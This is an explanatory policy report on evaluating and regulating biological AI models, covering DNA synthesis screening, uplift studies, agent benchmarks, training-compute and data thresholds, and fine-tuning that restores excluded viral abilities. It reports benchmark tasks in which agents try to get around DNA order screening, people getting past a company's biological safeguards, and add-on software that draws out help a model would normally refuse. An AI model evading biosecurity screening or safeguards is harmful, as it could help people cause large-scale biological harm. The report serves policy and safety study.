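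AI could make screening harder, because a new design may work like a dangerous protein without closely resembling it. Rivera cites a study in which several popular screening tools missed more than 10% of dangerous sequences that AI had redesigned. The tools' makers then updated their software to address the problem. Rivera wants future tools to predict what a sequence does as well as what it looks like, and warns against relying on screening alone because it comes so late.

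US screening rules are also incomplete. The May 2025 order required OSTP to revise the federal screening framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the resulting system as workable for federally funded science but calls on Congress to cover everyone else.

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a bill in January 2026 that could do this. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) would direct the Commerce Secretary to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). It would also create a place to test biosecurity tools and require the government to look for gaps in its existing powers.

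In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) finds unusually broad support for mandatory screening, including from both parties and industry. She still sees obstacles, such as congressional gridlock and the risk that suppliers will have too much influence over their regulator. If the US required screening for access to its market, foreign suppliers might adopt it without waiting for an international agreement.

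### Whether these controls can replace evaluation

DNA screening depends least on evaluating models. A supplier can check a sequence without knowing which model produced it, or whether a model was involved. The screening software needs regular testing, but that is work for suppliers and regulators.

Managed access depends on evaluation much more, because a developer has to know a model's risk level before choosing who may use it. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there is no established best practice for rating biological tools. A good assessment would require knowledge of weapons development and possible attackers, which many developers lack. As a starting point, they suggest considering how someone might misuse the model, whether it was trained on new experimental data, whether it can produce unfamiliar designs and how widely it works across organisms. A developer could answer many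 of these questions without running a dangerous test.

The rating would be rough, and developers might have reasons to make it low. Those who want to publish openly would prefer level 1. Experimental validation can also raise a model's rating, so a broad model may be rated level 2 partly because nobody has tested its designs in a laboratory. Counting validation is sensible if it makes a model more useful to an attacker, but an untested model may still be capable. Independent reviewers could correct some of these ratings if developers had to submit them.

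Setting data levels well also requires evaluation, because scientists would have to compare models trained with and without each type of data. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest that the operator of a secure research environment could require a safety evaluation before a developer took a trained model out, and should not release the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. A small laboratory could therefore still have to evaluate its model as a condition of using the data.

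Few experts expect one control to be enough. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND, a US research organisation, published a strategy in August with nine mitigations. RAND considers the risk potentially catastrophic but manageable if government, scientists, the public health sector and leading technology companies develop suitable safeguards. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026), a separate article in RAND's catalogue, favours a similarly broad mix, including enforcing existing protections for materials and equipment, checking records from design tools before DNA synthesis, and filtering what users put into biological models and what they get out. The filters would give developers some of the work.

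Spreading the work in this way makes sense for most academic models, which pose little risk and whose developers have little money. But it does not cover a privately funded developer who trains a capable model on public data and publishes the weights. Such a developer would need no grant or restricted data, and could ignore voluntary guidance on access. Without a testing duty, the main safeguard would be DNA screening, which would begin only after other people had the model.

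## Who builds the models that raise concern

Universities and research institutes build most biological AI models, while a few large companies build the most capable general-purpose ones. This is fairly well established, but there is much less evidence about who builds the small number of biological models that could contribute to large-scale harm. Those developers matter more in deciding who should have to test, because most biological models probably pose little risk.

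### Surveys of biological AI models

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience made the most direct attempt to find these models in their 2025 Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools. The team divided the field into eight categories, such as protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogens' properties (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index*). They found 1,131 tools, chose 57 at the frontier for closer study, and scored each of these on what it could be misused for and on how mature and available it was.

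RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools "red", meaning high concern, and 15 "amber", meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the red tools have capabilities such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

Chan and colleagues report that 8 of the 13 potentially dangerous tools (61.5%) were fully open source. They add that the index showed no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. Developers of the riskier tools therefore don't seem to have been more cautious about releasing them.

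These results give some support to the case for a law that covers more than the largest companies, but they don't show that dangerous tools are common. The team chose the 57 tools because they were advanced, so the 23% rated red does not apply to the whole field. If none of the tools left out deserved a red rating, the share would be about 1%. A red rating is a reason to examine a tool more closely, since the index was meant to help evaluators decide where to start. The 57 tools came from 24 countries, so no single country's law would reach all of their developers.

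Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has better evidence on what kind of organisation builds these models. Its *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* used a search of academic databases for papers that introduced new models, which returned about 34,000 results. Researchers used language models to filter the papers and extract details. The final database has 1,196 models released since September 2024, including leading general-purpose language models as well as biological ones. People checked 72 "notable" models by hand, along with every entry that reported a safeguard.

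Universities produced the vast majority of the models, followed by research institutes and then corporations. Epoch treats this as a broad pattern because it knew the developers' organisations for only about 72% of the models. It also worked from published papers, and drug companies may never publish the models they use internally, so universities probably account for a smaller share of all existing models than of the database.

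Corporations are far more prominent among the notable models. Epoch counts a model as notable if, for example, it appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, its paper has more than 100 citations, or it came from a well-known group. Their prominence there is some evidence that a law aimed at companies would cover many of the most influential models. But the notable group includes general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude, which raise the corporate share, and notable models aren't necessarily dangerous.

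The database also shows how openly developers release their models and how many report any safety work.

| Practice | Share of all 1,196 models |
|---|---|
| Published the code needed to run the model | 58% |
| Published the training data | 46% |
| Published the training code | 28% |
| Published the weights | 23% |
| Offered the model only through a programming interface | 3.8% |
| Documented any safeguard | 3.2% |
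| Documented a risk assessment before release | 2.5% |
| Reported a risk-related evaluation before release | 2.3% |

Large companies account for much of even the low figures at the bottom of the table. About 95% of the leading language models have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models, which is fewer than 20 models. Language models also make up 68% of the models whose developers reported a risk-related evaluation. The percentages imply that about 28 models had such an evaluation and that only about nine of these, including Evo 2, were not leading language models.

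In an earlier Epoch count, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov similarly found safeguards for fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models. The most capable models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards. The two counts selected models differently, so comparing them doesn't show whether developers have become more careful.

These figures strongly suggest that voluntary testing is rare outside the large companies, although some developers may have run tests without mentioning them in a paper. The figures don't show that testing is rare among the models that most need it. Nearly half of the models in the database are for protein engineering or small-molecule design, and many of those may need no biosecurity test. Of the 1,009 models with known training data, only 38 used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Lawmakers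 would learn more from the share of high-concern models whose developers had tested them.

About one in five of the models in the database, 253 in total, were fine-tuned from an existing model, and 58 of those were based on a single family of protein models, ESM-2. A law that covered only people who train models from scratch would miss all 253.

### What biological models can do so far

In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, assessed how much biological AI tools could help with three harmful uses. The tools could already help design toxins, but the harm would probably be local, since toxins do not spread from person to person. They might predict some features related to how severe a disease a pathogen causes, but a lack of data and the complexity of the biology limited them. No available tool could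 design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so.

The committee added that making and testing a design remained a major obstacle. AI helps most with ideas and designs, and does not necessarily make the laboratory work easier. However, the evidence for these judgements was limited, and the National Academies noted a "distinct lack" of empirical studies on the biosecurity risks of such tools.

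Researchers have since used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages (phages), which are viruses that infect bacteria. Chan and colleagues report that laboratory tests produced 16 working viruses whose sequences differed substantially from known ones. These viruses do not infect people, and phages are useful in medicine, for example as a possible treatment for antibiotic-resistant infections.

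This result makes the committee's statement about designing viruses out of date, at least if the statement covers all viruses. A model has now written whole viral genomes that worked, which is a large step beyond designing single proteins. Someone could still defend the statement by arguing that the researchers started from a known phage and so did not design a virus entirely from scratch. Chan and colleagues also cite work suggesting that Evo 2 produces working phage genomes only when they are fairly close to known sequences.

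The committee's narrower main conclusion still stands. *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, quotes the committee's finding that current tools could not be used to design and build transmissible agents "with epidemic or pandemic potential". A virus that could cause a pandemic would have to spread between people and evade their immune systems, among other things, and a phage does none of this. Chan and colleagues know of no published study that experimentally validated a new human pathogen designed by AI.

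The models used in the phage work came from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, so a law that covered only large developers of general-purpose models would not have required anyone to evaluate them. Still, Evo 2 was one of the largest biological models ever trained, and skilled scientists did the laboratory work. The result is a stronger reason to cover well-funded research institutes than to cover every small university group.

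The National Academies recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which officials watch for new data and capabilities and respond when particular ones appear. For example, if scientists assembled good data linking viral sequences to how outbreaks spread, officials would check for new models that could predict transmission. This strategy fits a law that covers few biological models now and more later. Someone would have to monitor the field continuously, as RAND plans to do with an online observatory that tracks and assesses new tools.

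### What general-purpose models add for novices

A small number of companies build the leading general-purpose models. Epoch found that risk assessments and evaluations for dangerous biological capabilities had become standard before release, including for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic have strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. This is weaker than finding that the models do help, and each company was assessing its own models.

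Companies also restrict some abilities that are useful to scientists. In August 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic does not make protein design generally available in its most capable model, although Claude had just designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), Anthropic reported in September that some people had got around its biological safeguards. The company described them as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm.

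Independent evidence on novices comes mainly from uplift studies, and Chan and colleagues review several. In an early OpenAI study with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement that was not statistically significant. A RAND exercise in which teams wrote attack plans found no significant difference in the plans' viability.

In a laboratory study, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on a series of tasks that resemble parts of a virology project. Of the novices with language models, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The difference was not statistically significant. The novices with language models did make modestly more progress on intermediate steps.

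So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If the two groups were about equal in size, roughly four people succeeded with a language model and five without one. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference then runs from about 9 percentage points worse with a model to about 6 points better. At the upper end, access to a model would have nearly doubled the success rate. The trial is good evidence that language models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

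The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for the more capable models released since. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis arguing that such trials understate the risk, because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people assume and newer models can accurately guide people through difficult procedures. However, a novice with accurate guidance may still fail.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect when novices did eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks on a computer, with no laboratory work. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The practical meaning of that ratio depends on how accurate novices were with only the internet, since it could describe a rise from 5% to about 21% or from 20% to about 83%.

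The two studies are compatible if language models help much more with analysis than with handling cells and liquids. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers directly because the tasks were so different. They make a similar point about a test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which the leading model scored 43.8% and virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own fields. A good score on written questions does not show that a model can guide someone through a whole project.

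Together, these studies make a reasonable case for testing the most widely used general-purpose models. They are much less useful for deciding whether small developers should have to test theirs. None of them measured what a trained scientist could gain from a specialised biological model, which is the main worry of people who want testing requirements to cover those models. Finding that novices gained little in a laboratory is therefore no reason to exempt a genome model that only experts can use.

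### Agents that operate biological tools

Two benchmarks published in 2026 test general-purpose models as agents. Researchers at SecureBio, a US biosecurity organisation, led both.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on three tasks: designing short pieces of DNA that join into a longer sequence, writing code for a laboratory robot that handles liquids, and trying to get around the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. For comparison, biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience tried the same tasks without help from AI, with up to five hours for each.

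Every model that produced scorable answers did better than the median expert. On a scale of 0 to 1, the experts' mean scores were 0.33 for designing DNA pieces, 0.22 for the screening task and 0.20 for the robot task. Some of the experts' mistakes were in programming, so part of the models' advantage came from being good at writing software. The models did worst on the screening task, which has no published method to follow.

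Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, using an older OpenAI model. A person told the model where the materials were, passed on any error messages and ran its code. All three attempts assembled harmless DNA correctly. This shows that an agent can carry out a routine procedure when someone has already set up the equipment, a much easier task than running a whole research project.

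In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could use specialised protein-design models. They asked 15 general-purpose models to plan a dual-use design project and carry out eight steps of it, some of which required ProteinMPNN or results from AlphaFold 3. They withheld the details that could help someone misuse the work. Eleven protein-design experts attempted three of the nine tasks.

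| Task, scored from 0 to 1 | Human experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the project | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Generate designs with ProteinMPNN | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choose the best designs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The agents were less impressive over the whole project. Only Gemini 3 Pro achieved a perfect score on every step at least once in ten attempts. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's success rates on the eight steps to estimate how often it would complete them all. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded every time on four of the steps, so only the other four lower its estimate:

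0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027

That is about 1 in 37, and the agent received correct answers from earlier steps whenever it needed them. An expert could improve the odds by spotting mistakes and trying again, but a novice might not notice them. The project also stopped at computer designs, so nobody knows whether the chosen proteins would have worked.

Companies' safeguards strongly affected the results on both benchmarks. Seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused every ABLE task. On ABC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every version of the screening task, even though Liu and colleagues had worded it to hide its purpose. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, rarely refused anything on ABC-Bench.

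Open-weight models were generally weaker on ABLE, especially on long tasks that involved a lot of tool use. Much of the gap for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 arose because they often stopped before using any tools. When Cai and colleagues left out those runs, the two models scored 0.96 and 0.97 on the ProteinMPNN task, higher than the human average, though they did less well at choosing the best designs. Someone who fixed the early stopping might therefore close a good part of the gap without training a stronger model.

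These results support requiring large developers to test their agents with biological tools attached, since testing the chatbot alone would miss much of what the agent can do. They also support covering capable open-weight developers, whatever their revenue. They offer little reason to retest ProteinMPNN every time a new agent can use it, because ProteinMPNN itself hasn't changed.

### Who would be responsible for a combination

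Combinations of agents and biological tools will probably become more common. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience says he expects scientists to send their questions to agents, which will use a set of narrow biological tools and explain the results in plain language. A dangerous result could then depend on the work of several developers, none of whom built the whole system.

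The ABLE tests, for example, combined work from several groups. Academic protein designers published ProteinMPNN in 2022, before agents could use it well. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold 3. Anthropic, Google and other companies built the agents, and researchers at SecureBio connected these parts. If a similar system helped someone cause harm, a regulator could plausibly blame any of these groups.

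The agent's developer is usually the best choice to do the testing when the agent lets people use a tool they could not otherwise run. A large company can pay for the tests, and if it hosts the agent itself, it can refuse requests and watch for suspicious use. ProteinMPNN's developers could not control or monitor use of their model once other people had downloaded it, and they could not have tested it with agents that did not yet exist.

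More than 1,000 biological tools are available and new ones keep appearing, so an agent's developer could not test every combination. It could test the agent with a standard set that included the most concerning tools, and repeat the tests when the agent or the set changed substantially. A government body could maintain the set, perhaps starting with the tools that RAND's team rated red. Small developers would then only need to answer questions about their tools or help evaluators run them.

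This arrangement works less well for a tool that is dangerous when an expert uses it, because the expert would not need the agent. To address that danger, the law would have to require the tool's developer to test it or let someone else do so.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when a third party builds on another company's model. Some research groups make biology agents by giving a language model specialised tools and instructions. One such agent, CRISPR-GPT, helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments. Chan and colleagues report that such added software can make a system more capable than the language model alone, and can even get the model to give help it would normally refuse. The group may not have trained any model, so a rule based on training compute would not cover it.

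If the tools in such a system include one already rated as a high concern, it would be reasonable for anyone who publishes or sells the system to check what the combination adds. They know which tools and instructions it uses, and the original developers may not. But a full evaluation would be excessive for a student who connects a chatbot to an ordinary protein-folding program. Neither ABC-Bench nor ABLE compared specialised biology agents from different developers, so there is little evidence on how many of these systems would need more than a brief check.

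Recent US policy mostly does not cover the developers. According to the Congressional Research Service, a White House policy of July 2026 on high-risk biological research applies when scientists plan to make or modify a dangerous agent based on computer work. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing models, unless an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern, is involved. A separate policy of 5 November 2026 requires scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. It places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of biological tools or of the AI models that support them. Under both policies, a system combining such a tool with an AI model would normally draw scrutiny only when someone planned to make what it had designed.

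## Whether a legal threshold can pick out the right models

A testing duty has to take effect before release, because nobody can recall published weights. Lawmakers therefore need a trigger, a fact about a model or its developer that brings the duty into force. They could use training compute, the kind of training data, the developer's finances, the model's measured capabilities, or a list kept by an expert body.

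| Trigger | What a regulator must know | When it can know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How many operations the training uses | Before training, from the developer's plans | Misses small models trained on sensitive data |
| Kind of training data | What the dataset contains and which data are sensitive | Before training | Needs an agreed list of sensitive data |
| Revenue or spending | The developer's accounts | Before training, from past accounts | Has little to do with what a biological model can do |
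| Measured capability | Test results | After training | Developers must test to learn whether they must test |
| Expert listing | Enough about each model to judge it | Usually after publication | Comes too late for many new models |

### The American threshold of 2023

The US government briefly used both compute and type of training data to decide which models companies had to report. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models in general and 10²³ for those trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Both figures applied only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions, which it then had to keep up to date (Federal Register, 2023).

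Companies above either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and how the model performed in red-teaming. The order gave officials no power to block a release, and at first it did not clearly require testing. Until the government's standards institute published guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report only the results of tests they had already run.

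The order may not have required universities to report on their models. That duty applied to "companies", whereas the duty to report large computing clusters applied to companies, individuals and "other organizations or entities". The difference suggests that the drafters left universities out deliberately.

In early 2024, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified only one model above the biological threshold, a protein model called xTrimoPGLM-100B. Training it took about 6 × 10²³ operations, on 768 chips running for more than five months. Its developers were Tsinghua University and BioMap, a Chinese biotechnology company. The Commerce Department was collecting information from US companies, so it probably could not have required these developers to report the model.

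ESM3 crossed the threshold later in 2024. Halstead also counts Galactica, a Meta language model trained partly on protein and DNA databases. Epoch AI thinks the biological threshold probably did not apply to Galactica, because most of its training data were not biological. If so, of the three models, ESM3 was the only American one that the lower threshold covered.

The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 and proposed quarterly reporting that September, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024). *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, gives the proposed threshold as 10²⁶ operations, with no separate figure for biology. A final rule in that form would have exempted every known biological model.

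President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists it as defunct. The biological threshold lasted less than 15 months, too short to show whether the reports would have been useful.

### Seven models against three thresholds

The table below places seven biological models by training compute. Moulange and colleagues estimated the figure for RoseTTAFold, and Smith and colleagues give the one for AlphaFold 2. The figure for the largest ESM3 is the one Hopkins gives. The smallest ESM3's comes from the rule of thumb that multiplies parameters by tokens by six. The same rule gives an estimate for Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters and learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA:

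6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

| Model | Developer | Training compute | Compared with 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | Academic laboratory | At most 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.4% |
| AlphaFold 2 | Google DeepMind | About 3 × 10²¹ | 3% |
| ESM3, smallest version | EvolutionaryScale | About 6.5 × 10²¹ | 7% |
| ESM2-15B | Meta | Between 10²² and 10²³ | 10% or more |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Tsinghua University and BioMap | About 6 × 10²³ | 6 times |
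| ESM3, largest version | EvolutionaryScale | About 10²⁴ | 10 times |
| Evo 2 | Arc Institute and partners | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22 times |

A threshold of 10²³ operations covers three of the seven models. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and the American states' threshold of 10²⁶ cover none, whether or not the models count as general-purpose. Evo 2 would have needed roughly five times as much compute to reach the European threshold and 45 times as much to reach the American one.

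A model trained with more than 10²³ operations is not necessarily dangerous, because compute measures how much calculation went into training, regardless of what the model was learning about. In UniProtKB, a widely used protein database, 97% of entries come from cellular organisms such as animals, plants and bacteria. Only 2% come from viruses, and only some of those are known to cause disease. A developer could use 10²⁴ operations to train on such data and get a model that is excellent at designing industrial enzymes but poor at anything related to pandemics. The developers of Evo 2 also removed some viral sequences from its training data, which should have made it less capable with viruses than its size suggests.

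The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security did not want to rely on compute alone, because a small model isn't necessarily safe. Epoch AI found in February 2026 that the amount and quality of data seemed to limit biological models more than compute did, and that compute might matter even less for misuse. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to choose some models for a closer look, but it can't reliably rule out the others.

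### Falling training costs

As chips get cheaper, smaller groups can afford the same number of training operations, so a fixed compute threshold gradually covers developers who may not be able to pay for an evaluation. Epoch AI puts the cost of a run of 10²⁴ operations in the high millions of dollars. If the price of computing halved every two years, a run that costs $8 million today would cost $250,000 in ten years.

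Better algorithms have the opposite effect. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 6 × 10²² in four years, which is below the old American threshold. Both rates are hypothetical, but both trends are reasons to revise a threshold regularly, as the Johns Hopkins center recommends.

Regulators would find it hard to plan those revisions far ahead. In early 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train biological models had grown eight- to tenfold a year for six years. If compute had kept growing ninefold a year from the amount used for xTrimoPGLM-100B, the largest models would have passed 10²⁶ operations before the end of 2025. But two years after Epoch AI's estimate, the highest reported figures were still around 10²⁴. Villalobos and Atanasov had already described a notable slowdown after 2021. An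 official who set the threshold by extending the earlier trend would have put it far too high.

A regulator would also depend on developers to report their compute, which they can calculate themselves but outsiders often can't work out from a paper. Only 163 of the 361 biological models in one Epoch AI dataset had compute estimates.

### Sensitive data as a trigger

NTI's *Risky Business* recommends that policymakers consider the amount and kind of training data as well as compute. A developer knows what data it plans to use before training begins, so a threshold based on data can apply as early as one based on compute. Data is also more closely tied to what the model will learn than compute is.

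The 2023 order's data criterion was crude, because "primarily biological" measures how much of the training data is biological, not how sensitive it is. Epoch AI illustrated the problem with a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, which typically learns from around ten trillion tokens. The roughly seven billion known protein sequences, at about 200 tokens each, come to 1.4 trillion tokens, or 14% of the total. A developer could therefore have included every known protein sequence without the model being "primarily biological", and would have had to report it only if training used more than 10²⁶ operations.

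A rule covering any model trained on specified sensitive data, whatever their share of the training set, would close this gap. But it would need a list of those data that developers and regulators both accepted. The Johns Hopkins center asked the government for formal guidance on which public datasets and virus families developers should leave out of training. The five Biosecurity Data Levels proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues could supply the categories, although they would apply only to new data. A list that was too broad would cover a good deal of ordinary vaccine research, while one that was too narrow would omit data that become useful to an attacker only when combined with something else.

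The US government is well placed to begin such a list. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that the government owns, partly funds or helps others contribute to many of the largest biological databases. The government could label sensitive datasets where scientists download them, so that small laboratories would not have to classify the data themselves.

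Checking compliance would be harder, because a regulator would usually have only the developer's description of its training data. The Johns Hopkins center wants the government to develop tools that can detect sensitive data in a training set. Scientists also disagree about how far a model's abilities depend on particular data. Removing viral data weakened ESM3 on viral proteins. But when researchers trained OpenFold, an open version of AlphaFold 2, without broad categories of protein shape, it still predicted those shapes almost as well. If other biological models can generalise like this, some could acquire a dangerous ability without training on any of the listed data.

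### Revenue and spending

A company's accounts are easy to check and show whether it can afford an evaluation, but they show little about its biological models. Smith and colleagues reject using the developer's characteristics to choose which tools to evaluate, because leading tools come from many kinds of organisation.

A revenue threshold of $500 million would cover AlphaFold 2 and ESM2-15B in the table, because Google and Meta built them. It would probably cover none of the three models above the 10²³ compute threshold, whose developers were a start-up, a non-profit and its partners, and a Chinese university working with a biotechnology company. The revenue and compute triggers would therefore probably select entirely different models. A developer's finances are more useful for deciding who should pay for a test if a model is found to need one on other grounds.

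### The circularity of a capability trigger

If the law required testing only for models with a dangerous capability, a developer would often have to test its model to learn whether the law required a test. Lawmakers might still choose such a rule because they care about what a model can do, and Senator Warner's bill defines frontier models in roughly this way. Under this rule, a careful laboratory that was unsure about its model would pay for an evaluation even if the law turned out not to require one, while a careless laboratory could skip the evaluation and say it had no reason to think the law applied.

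The 2023 order had the same problem. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by whether it performed, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Officials could not tell from a training plan whether a model would reach that level. In practice, who had to report depended on the compute thresholds.

A regulator could identify models of concern from evidence that developers already produce, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security would when a developer claims a capability of concern. For example, the developers of a model for vaccine designers might measure how well it predicts which new variants of a virus will escape immunity, to show that it works. A regulator could read the result in their paper without ordering a new test.

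Relying on developers' claims works less well for abilities with no ordinary scientific use. Few developers would measure whether their model could get a design past the checks on DNA orders, for example. Relying on claims also gives developers a reason to describe their models modestly or leave out a benchmark. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking specific questions about what the developer measured and treating an obvious omission as a reason to look more closely.

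### Listing by an expert body

An expert body could name the models, or kinds of model, that need testing, rather than use a formula. It could weigh compute, data and published results together, and respond when a small model turned out to be unusually capable. Halstead proposes that governments base such judgements on regular reviews of published research, and Smith and colleagues propose something similar.

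Timing is again the main problem, since a model's weights may be public by the time experts read about it. Listing a category in advance would give developers earlier notice. For instance, a laboratory planning a model that predicts how easily viruses spread could check whether that category was listed before starting work.

Secrecy also complicates a legal list. Halstead thinks governments should not publish their reviews, since even a summary of published work could draw attention to dangerous information. But developers can comply with a list only if they know what is on it. Officials could publish broad categories and privately tell developers which of their models are covered, although developers would need a way to see and challenge the reasons.

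### Screening many models and testing few

Regulators could combine triggers by asking many developers to complete a short questionnaire and requiring a full evaluation only when the answers were worrying. The questionnaire could cover compute, training data, intended uses and results on standard benchmarks. A developer could give its plans before training and update its answers before release. Nobody would have to test a model just to complete the questionnaire, which would remove most of the circularity.

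Epoch AI faced a similar task when it filtered papers for its database of biological models. A language model first labelled each paper "yes", "no" or "maybe" from its title and abstract alone. Epoch AI kept the "maybe" papers for a full reading because missing a relevant paper would be worse than reading an irrelevant one. A regulator would have to make the same choice about doubtful models, with much more at stake.

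An example with invented numbers shows what that choice involves. Suppose developers release 1,200 biological models, 20 of them have a capability of concern, and a full evaluation always gives the right answer. A compute threshold covers ten models, three of them dangerous. A narrow questionnaire flags 80% of the dangerous models and 5% of the harmless ones, while a broad one flags 95% and 20%.

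| Method | Full evaluations | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold alone | 10 | 17 | 7 |
| Narrow questionnaire | 75 | 4 | 59 |
| Broad questionnaire | 255 | 1 | 236 |
| Test every model | 1,200 | 0 | 1,180 |

The broad questionnaire finds three more dangerous models than the narrow one but requires 180 more evaluations, or 60 for each extra model. If an evaluation cost $50,000, finding each extra model would cost $3 million. That would be well worth paying if the model could help cause a pandemic, but hard to justify if it gave an expert only a little help. Testing the remaining 945 models to find the last dangerous one would cost more than $47 million.

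The answer also depends on how many dangerous models exist, which nobody knows. If only five of the 1,200 were dangerous, about 244 models would still need evaluation under the broad questionnaire. Developers' burden would be almost the same, but finding each dangerous model would take about 51 evaluations instead of 13. A regulator could start with a broad questionnaire and narrow it if evaluations kept turning up no dangerous models.

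Wrong answers from developers would weaken the system more than a badly chosen cut-off. If the developers of five of the 20 dangerous models gave answers that made their models look harmless, by mistake or on purpose, the broad questionnaire would miss about six dangerous models instead of one. Random checks would not help much because dangerous models are so rare. In the original example, a regulator who fully evaluated 50 of the 945 models that the broad questionnaire had cleared would have only about a 5% chance of finding the dangerous one. The regulator would probably do better to compare developers' answers with their papers and with what other scientists later reported the models could do.

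## Open release and the people who modify models

A test result applies to the version of a model that the evaluators had. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people can alter the model and may give it abilities that the tested version lacked. The developer can't recall the copies or see how people use them, and Chan and colleagues conclude that monitoring, withdrawing access and screening outputs all become unenforceable.

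Lawmakers have to decide who is responsible for a model once anyone can copy and change it. Their decision depends partly on whether a developer can build in a safeguard that still works after those changes.

### Leaving viral data out of training

Developers of biological models have mostly relied on data exclusion, which means leaving sensitive data out of training. Evo 2's developers left out the same kind of data as for the first Evo, and EvolutionaryScale left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for the version of ESM3 that anyone can download.

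Many of the experts who contributed to a 2024 NTI report doubted that removing hazardous data from training would be an effective safeguard (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*). Developers want biological models to do well on tasks they have not seen before, so a model might infer what was removed. Interviewees also worried that removing data would make models worse at other tasks.

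Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested these concerns by training versions of the ESM-2 protein models with and without viral proteins. Excluding viral proteins mostly affected predictions about viral proteins. Larger models normally predict the effects of changes to proteins better than smaller ones. Models trained without viral proteins gained only 36% of that improvement on viral proteins, but 99% of it on other proteins. When the team removed only some virus families, performance fell mainly on those families.

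But further training on the excluded proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. This took less than $80 of computing even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in a smaller version of Evo 2. Modest further training on some viruses also improved the model's performance on their close relatives, but much less, or not at all, on more distant ones. The training made the model better at predicting how changes affect human viruses, too. The average correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements rose from 0.03 to 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. That correlation was still weak, but it approached the score of a model trained without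 the exclusion.

A model may have some of the abilities its developers tried to exclude, even without further training. Chan and colleagues cite a red-teaming study in which ESM3 often reconstructed known hazardous proteins from partial information, although its developers had removed sensitive sequences from the training data.

None of this shows that the modified models could help someone cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet links scores like these to biological risk. They also tested only one family of models, which does relatively poorly on viral proteins, and they did not count the cost of finding suitable data.

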